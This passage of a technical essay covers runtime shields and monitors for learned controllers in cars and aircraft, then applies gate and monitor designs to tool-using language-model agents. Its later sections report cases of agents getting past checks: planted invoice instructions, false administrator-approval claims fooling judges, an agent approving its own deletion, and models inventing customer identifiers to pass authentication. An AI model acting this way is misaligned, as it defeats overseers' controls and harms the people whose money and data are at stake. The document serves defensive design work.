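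A second, smaller network, trained with more emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. But a network verifier found 11,059 regions of inputs with unsafe behaviour, and simulations based on them produced 4,852 crashes even in the default traffic. In 181 cases the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator approximates motion in short steps. With finer steps, they disappeared, while nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained. The proof was right in this case, but when a proof and a simulator disagree, it takes measurements on a real car to show which is wrong.

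A run-time monitor can check the model of the plant by comparing each observed movement with the movements the model allows. The shield normally intervenes only while the observed movements fit the model. In the simulator Prebet and colleagues used, mismatches were so frequent that this check would have disabled the shield in most situations, so they tested only whether the current state was within the proof's invariant. This kept the shield active, but the weaker check can miss a car that no longer moves as the model predicts.

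The proved property concerns two cars in one lane, so it still holds if a car cuts in from the next lane and the two collide sideways. When the researchers verified the second network with up to three further cars, they assumed that each car ahead was slower than the one in front of it, so that the vehicle directly in front could avoid a crash. Suppose the car and the vehicle in front both travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². The rule then lets the car hold its speed with a gap of just over 2 m, but if the vehicle in front hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the car needs 25 m to brake to a stop.

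A monitor derived from the property can't reveal hazards that the property leaves out. Engineers have to find such hazards some other way, for example by studying accident reports.

### When one network supplies every reading

Learned perception is the hardest case, because a network's errors have no obvious limit. A distance sensor may be wrong by a few centimetres, but a camera network can miss a lorry completely.

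Suppose the policy, the wrapper and the fallback controller all use one camera network's estimate of the gap. An overturned lorry looks unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network reports an empty road. The policy proposes +2 m/s², the stopping rule accepts it, and the decision module does not switch to the fallback. Even if the fallback did take over, it might steer into the lorry. The components' agreement is not evidence that the road is clear, because they all rely on the same wrong estimate. An attacker could cause the same failure with a pattern that makes the network miss an obstacle.

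*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that a perception component should report each object with the supporting evidence, an uncertainty estimate and the conditions under which the result is reliable. The wrapper can use this information to reject doubtful readings. The information doesn't help if the network reports a wrong result with high confidence, or if the obstacle is missing from its list of objects.

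### A separate sensor for the safety check

The most direct remedy is to give the wrapper a sensor and an algorithm that the policy's network can't affect. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, do this for obstacle detection, applying the Simplex idea of a verified backup to perception. Their safety layer uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a conventional algorithm that groups nearby points into objects. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

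y ≥ kx + m,

where k and m depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

This formula determines how fast the car may drive. Suppose k = 0.01 and m = 0.2 m. The algorithm is then certain to detect an obstacle 60 cm high within 40 m, and the stopping rule allows speeds of up to about 24 m/s. For an obstacle 30 cm high, detection is certain only within 10 m, so the car would have to stay below 12 m/s.

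The proof holds however badly the driving network detects obstacles. It assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary, although the car is also safe if they are moving away from it. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

An earlier version, Perception Simplex, braked for harmless obstacles beside the road because its safety layer did not take lanes into account. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the driving network's lane detection. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a driving network that they had forced to overlook an obstacle, with ten runs per setup:

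| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving network alone | Crashed in every run | Completed 10 routes |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 1 route |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 7 routes |

In a separate test, the safety layer sent the missed obstacle's position to a planner that could accept it. The planner changed lanes early enough to finish the route in 29 of 39 runs.

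Bansal and colleagues worked out when the safety layer may use the network's output even though it has a separate sensor. They drew the software as a graph, with arrows from each function to the functions that depend on it. The safety layer may use a function that has no path to or from the obstacle detector. It must not use an earlier stage that feeds the detector, because a single fault there could make both the detector and the safety layer fail.

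Lane detection passes this test, but the theorem also assumes the lanes are correct. In the experiment, one end-to-end model detected both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensor data, so an unfamiliar scene could corrupt both. The safety layer might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and only release the throttle.

The paper gives formulas for this double fault. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does so without a safety layer, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The probability of failure is then

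- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no safety layer.

With f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5, these are 10%, 32.5% and 55%. Bansal and colleagues reply that wrong lanes are dangerous in any case and that neither design's guarantee covers a double fault. That is true, but when both outputs come from one network, a double fault may not be rare.

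### Margins and sets of possible states

A separate sensor still has measurement errors. If the reported gap is never wrong by more than e metres and the reported speed by more than s m/s, the wrapper can subtract e from the gap and add s to the speed before it applies the stopping rule. The original proof still works, because any action that passes with these cautious values also passes with the true ones. With e = 1 m and s = 0.5 m/s, the reported gap required at 20 m/s for a = 0 rises only from 27.0 to 29.3 m. However, the proof requires that the errors never exceed these bounds, and no reasonable margin covers a network that misses the obstacle altogether.

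Earlier readings can narrow the range of possible gaps. Suppose readings are accurate to within 3 m, and the sensor reports 40 m. The true gap is between 37 and 43 m, and one tick later, at a constant 20 m/s, it is between 35 and 41 m. If the next reading is 36 m, the gap must also be between 33 and 39 m. Both ranges hold only between 35 and 39 m, so the wrapper can use 35 m as the worst case rather than 33 m. If the next reading is 30 m instead, the ranges don't overlap. Either the sensor or the model of the car's motion must be wrong, and the wrapper should switch to a fallback that doesn't depend on that sensor.

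*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses this principle to build shields that, like those for delayed observations, track every possible current state and allow only actions that are safe for all of them. The model needs no probabilities, but the proof that the agent never enters a bad state holds only if the model includes every transition that can really happen. Extra transitions make the shield more cautious but don't invalidate the proof.

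A camera network may occasionally mistake almost any state for any other. If "no obstacle" can always be an error, the possible states always include one with an obstacle right in front of the car, so the shield never lets the car drive. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) shows that shields that ignore probabilities in this way can be too conservative to be usable.

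### Monitoring the network's outputs

Păsăreanu and colleagues showed how to prove an aircraft safe without trusting its perception network or adding a sensor. They treated the network's estimate as an arbitrary input to a model of the controller and the aircraft. An algorithm then worked backwards from every state in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. It produced the *weakest assumption*, an automaton that accepts as many sequences of estimates as possible without allowing a violation. During operation, this automaton monitors the network and aborts the run at the first estimate it rejects.

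For example, the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. After one left turn it is left of the line and pointing left. The monitor now accepts only estimates that make the controller turn right. If the network estimates that the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, the monitor aborts, because the controller would drive straight on and leave the taxiway.

The guarantee can hold for any network because the modeled aircraft always responds to a command in the same way, so its starting point and the commands so far determine its position. The monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely occupy. The proof requires a known starting point and an exact model of the motion. If a gust of wind pushes the aircraft sideways, the monitor tracks the wrong position.

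The method scales reasonably well, since the tool generated a monitor with 301 states in 82 seconds for a network with 303 possible outputs. But the monitor often has to abort. The probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. The method also doesn't transfer directly to the car, which can't calculate the distance to an unknown obstacle from its own commands and so needs something reliable to detect the obstacle first.

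### Guarantees with a probability

Other methods allow for some perception failures and aim to limit how often they happen. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network returns a set of possible states instead of one. Conformal prediction uses labelled test data to make these sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

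A 99% guarantee is weak for a controller that runs all day. At ten images per second, it allows an average of one miss every ten seconds. Most misses may be harmless, but they could cluster in situations that are difficult for the network.

The guarantee also assumes that the images on the road come from the same distribution as the test data. The shield can break this assumption because it changes where the vehicle goes, and therefore which images the network receives. Scarbro and colleagues leave a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work. In their simulation of a taxiing aircraft, higher coverage led to fewer failures, but the larger sets more often left no action that was safe in every state.

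Small risks add up even when perception is perfect. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ each, and at least one such action is always available, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, this bound reaches 96% after 30 steps. The real risk may be far lower, but the theorem does not prove this.

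Scarbro and Mangal avoid the problem of changing routes by estimating a separate error rate for each true state, because these rates don't depend on how often the vehicle visits the state. The test data is limited, so they estimate each rate as an interval, and the shield calculates the worst case over all the intervals.

Their worked example has two states, which can stand for a clear road and an obstacle. Suppose the probability that the road is clear is currently between 40% and 60%. The network reports "clear" 70 to 90% of the time on a clear road, and 20 to 40% of the time when there is an obstacle. After a report of "clear", the lowest possible probability of a clear road is

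0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%,

and the highest is 87%. A shield that requires at least 60% would still forbid the car to accelerate.

The shield improved safety in four case studies. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling lacks the guarantee. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds with high probability over the choice of test data, provided the true error rates lie within the intervals.

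Those intervals can be uncomfortably wide. If a network misses no obstacles in 1,000 test images, the 95% interval for its miss rate extends to 0.37%, or about one image in 270. The interval accounts for the small number of images, but not for conditions absent from them, such as fog. An attacker who can choose what the camera sees might raise the miss rate to 100%, so a car that must withstand such attacks needs a way to detect obstacles without the network.

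## Applying the same design to language-model agents

A language-model *agent* is a language model in a loop with software tools. The model reads a request, proposes a tool call such as "refund $80 on order 5512", reads the result and proposes the next call. The tools change databases, mailboxes and bank accounts instead of moving a car, but the model that chooses the calls is as hard to predict as a driving policy. Most parts of the car's design have a close counterpart:

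| In the car | In a tool-using agent |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed acceleration | Proposed tool call |
| Stopping rule | Permission check before each call |
| Values stored between ticks | Workflow state, such as which approvals and payments have happened |
| Distance sensor | Tool results and stored records |
| Fallback controller | Refusal, or review by a person |
| Tick of 100 ms | One event, such as a proposed call or an approval |

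Many tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that company policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this in simulated airline customer service, where the cancellation rules appear only in the model's written instructions. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without an error message.

### No payment before approval

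Suppose an agent pays invoices, and a manager has to approve each payment first. The simplest observer for this rule needs two equations:

```
node ApprovedFirst(approve, pay: bool) returns (ok: bool);
var seen: bool;
let
  seen = false -> pre (seen or approve);
  ok = not pay or seen;
tel
```

The observer reports a payment made without any earlier approval, but only after the money has been sent. The rule is also too weak, because a single approval for $80 permits every later payment, regardless of amount or recipient. The enforcer below ties each payment to its own approval and decides in the same tick whether to release the payment. The input `ask` is true when the model proposes a payment, and amounts are in whole dollars.

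```
node PayGate(approve: bool; okPayee, okAmount: int;
             ask: bool; payee, amount: int)
returns (pay: bool);
var open: bool; p, m: int;
let
  open = false -> pre (approve or (open and not pay));
  p = 0 -> pre (if approve then okPayee else p);
  m = 0 -> pre (if approve then okAmount else m);
  pay = ask and open and payee = p and amount = m;
tel
```

While `open` is true, an unused approval for payee `p` and amount `m` is waiting. Here is a short run:

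| Tick | Event | Approval waiting | Payment released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Model proposes $80 to supplier 7 | None | No |
| 1 | Manager approves $80 to supplier 7 | None | No |
| 2 | Model proposes $800 to supplier 7 | $80 to supplier 7 | No |
| 3 | Model proposes $80 to supplier 7 | $80 to supplier 7 | Yes |
| 4 | Model proposes $80 to supplier 7 again | None | No |

The proof is by induction on the ticks. The invariant is that whenever `open` is true, the manager approved exactly `p` and `m` in an earlier tick, and no payment has used that approval. This holds at the start because `open` is false. An approval stores new values, a payment uses them up, and nothing else changes them. Each released payment therefore matches a separate earlier approval. The proof treats the model's proposals as arbitrary inputs, so the guarantee holds whatever text the model produces, even if an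 attacker has planted instructions in an invoice. The proof does not show that the invoice was genuine or that the manager read it.

As in the car, the guarantee holds only if nothing can bypass the gate. An agent that can also run shell commands may be able to reach the payment service directly. The gate also has to refuse calls when something goes wrong. Reddy and colleagues built gates that let a call through if the gate itself crashes, which avoids needless refusals but gives up the guarantee.

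The approval must also come from the manager, not the model. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor that checked whether each destructive action had an earlier approval. In one recorded attack, the agent called `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`. The monitor counted the agent's own call as an approval and raised no alarm.

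### Which rules a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* proves that a gate of this kind can enforce exactly the safety properties whose permitted histories its stored state can recognise. The payment gate only has to store one approval. A daily limit per recipient needs a running total for each recipient and a clock that the model can't influence. The paper also describes a restricted rule language that covers spending limits and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access". An algorithm can always decide whether a set of rules in this language ever forbids anything, which isn't true of the language with two freely adjustable counters.

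No such gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate has to release or block a payment before it can observe whether a confirmation follows. If it releases the payment, the model may never confirm, and the gate can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed.

Planning ahead avoids part of this problem. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a plan as a small program with states and branches before it calls any tool. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every path through the plan follows the rules, including required follow-ups such as reading a file back after writing it. The model can still depart from the plan, so a monitor checks each call at run time and looks for missing follow-ups when the task ends. This final check turns the requirement into a safety property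 that the agent may not declare the task finished until it has done the follow-ups, so an agent that never finishes still satisfies the property.

### Violations and task success

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. In one test case, a customer asked to return a camera, and an agent supervised by a second language model looked up the order and disclosed its details before verifying the customer's identity. Agent-C allows the lookup only after a successful identity check that matches the order's owner. For each proposed call, an SMT solver determines whether the history could still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, the model must generate a different call.

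The table compares agents using the same models with and without enforcement. Kamath and colleagues, like He and colleagues, count a task as a success only if the agent completes it without a violation. Reddy and colleagues count it as a success if the final database is correct.

| Study | Model and tasks | Compliance (%) | Task success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, customer service | 77.4 → 100 | 71.8 → 75.2 |
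| Kamath and colleagues | GPT-5, customer service | 83.7 → 100 | 66.1 → 70.6 |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 82.0 → 100 | 52.0 → 88.0 |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 87.7 → 100 | 46.5 → 90.4 |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, files and documents | 55.8 → 100 | 11.6 → 18.6 |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini, airline | – | 29.6 → 42.0 |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-5.2, airline | – | 61.2 → 71.6 |

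Soteria's perfect compliance scores confirm that its monitor works, but not that its formal rules capture the airline's policy, because the monitor blocks the same calls that the evaluation counts as violations. He and colleagues wrote 24 to 41 rules per benchmark, in a few hours each, and had to correct some and add others while auditing the results. The monitor was still necessary, since two smaller models committed 12 and 22 violations on the airline tasks when they had verified plans but no monitor.

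The rise in task success is more surprising, since a gate can only block calls. Reddy and colleagues explain it by the silent failures: a forbidden cancellation ruins the task if it goes through, but an agent that is refused and told why can still complete the task properly. On tasks where a gate intervened, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on other tasks could have been due to chance. One gate, which checked whether a booking could be cancelled, accounted for almost all of the gain and was right in all 161 of its interventions. Another was right only 5% of the time. In a retail domain whose tools already reject forbidden calls, the gates added little.

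Enforcement can also leave an agent stuck. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models with 9 and 20 billion parameters. The verifiers intervened in up to 94% of episodes, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After an intervention, the agents succeeded at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. The checking multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

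These verifiers were language models themselves, and after three rejected attempts the system carried out the last proposal anyway, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a deterministic gate can guarantee. It is better evidence that a stricter gate will not help a weak model that can't recover from a refusal by finding another approach.

Even Opus 4.6 completed only 18.6% of the file and document tasks under Soteria, compared with 30.2% without enforcement if violations are ignored. Whether the lower rate is worth accepting depends on how much harm the violations would have done. For payments, a clear rule, reliable records and a capable model make a strong case for a gate.

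### Taking the control flow out of the model

Besides refusing calls, a wrapper can decide which step comes next and ask the model only for the content of that step. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of summarising eight web pages. A model that runs its own loop may fetch one page twice and skip another, while an ordinary `for` loop visits each page once. The paper's agent for operating a computer completed 86.8% of the tasks in a standard benchmark in at most 15 steps, compared with 72.1% in up to 100 steps for another agent with the same model. The second figure comes from a public leaderboard, so the two agents may differ in more than whether the model runs the loop.

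Lwin and Kumar (2026) found smaller differences in a more controlled comparison, *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, which kept the models, prompts and tools the same and varied only the control flow. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the translated programs gave the right output on 96.6% of tests when the sequence of steps was fixed and 96.4% when the model chose it. The fixed sequence had slightly better worst cases and used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens, but it produced a fully working program in 90.2% of runs, compared with 91.8% when the model chose. Results for the other two models followed the same pattern.

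In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tried to separate the contribution of deterministic checks from that of language-model judges. Their agent used search tools to answer questions that each required four linked facts. Deterministic checks, such as testing whether an answer was empty or of the wrong type, made eight of the nine observed corrections at no extra model cost. The plain agent answered none of the five questions and kept searching until it hit a limit. A version with checks but no planner answered four and declined the fifth.

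This is a pilot with 47 runs and one 8-billion-parameter model. Afoud and Wu point out that the checked versions also refused to repeat an identical search, which alone might have prevented the endless loops. The checks also missed an error in one run, where the agent needed the name of a navigator, picked the wrong person, and arrived at James Cook. Each intermediate answer was a real name of the right type from a retrieved text, so every check passed.

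When several agents work together, they can also *deadlock*, with each waiting for a message that will never come. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, prevent this by construction. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. The engineer writes one workflow for the whole group, and a tool derives each participant's program from it. Each branch and loop has an owner, a participant that sends the outcome to the others involved. Bollig and colleagues proved in Lean, a proof checker, that every partial run can be extended to a complete one, whatever the models output.

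The theorem assumes that loops end and doesn't guarantee that a model call returns. Bollig and colleagues leave stale and non-returning calls to future work. A synchronous wrapper already handles both with deadlines and default commands.

The charts also show the order of approval and action. In the paper's first example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and then immediately to the agent that executes it. The reviewer's comments go into the final summary, but the agent doesn't wait for them. To require approval, the engineer has to route the plan through the reviewer. Deadlock freedom doesn't rule out such mistakes or wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own workflows for an arithmetic task, all ten passed the tool's checks at the first attempt, but only six computed the right result.

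### Where agents fit the design badly

An agent has no natural tick. The car's wrapper samples the world every 100 ms, but approvals, tool results and proposals arrive at irregular times and often in parallel. If two copies of a payment gate read the same approval at the same moment, both may release the money. One gate that handles all payments in sequence avoids this, because each event gets its own tick. It still needs a timer to react when an expected event, such as an approval, never arrives.

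Larger systems may need several clocks. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) describes nested logical clocks, in which a shared clock advances only when every component accepts the proposed joint change. Gopinath proves that local rules then combine into global ones, but notes that a separate proof must connect the model to the software's real effects.

Free text is harder to check than an acceleration, because there are no equations for predicting the effect of an email as there are for an acceleration. A gate can check the recipient against a list, but enforcing a rule such as "never send private data" requires judging what the text means. In tests for *What Can Be Enforced?*, a language-model judge set to miss about 1% of harmful requests also blocked 78% of harmless ones. Adding a short false claim of administrator approval to the text raised the share of violations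 missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges.

False records can cause a gate to make the wrong decision, much as a faulty sensor can for the car's wrapper. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line defeated a simple check on where a payee came from in 94 to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the payee to the specific lookup that produced it fixed this problem. Sah and colleagues describe models that invented customer identifiers to get past an authentication step. A rule that only requires an earlier authentication call may miss this, so Agent-C also compares the customer with the order's owner.

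Refusal is a better fallback for an agent than for a car, because a bank account, unlike a moving car, can stay as it is while the gate waits. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes treating a model's output as a draft until a fixed check accepts it. This works for a software patch, which can wait for its tests. But many actions, such as sending an email or a payment, can't be undone, so the check has to come before the action. A refusal can also come too late. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the gate then forbids the replacement booking, the customer has no flight. The gate should have refused the cancellation, just as the car's wrapper has to brake while the car still has room to stop.

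Human review also has limits. The rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in banking. The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every call of a risky type. A person who had to review about four in five ordinary banking tasks might soon approve them without looking.

Harm can build up over steps that are each permitted. For example, if payments under $1,000 need no approval, an attacker could persuade the agent to send $900 ten times, for a total loss of $9,000. A limit on the running total per recipient stops this version of the attack. If the attacker uses ten accounts, the gate also needs a limit on the total across all recipients, and its designer has to anticipate that need before an attack happens.
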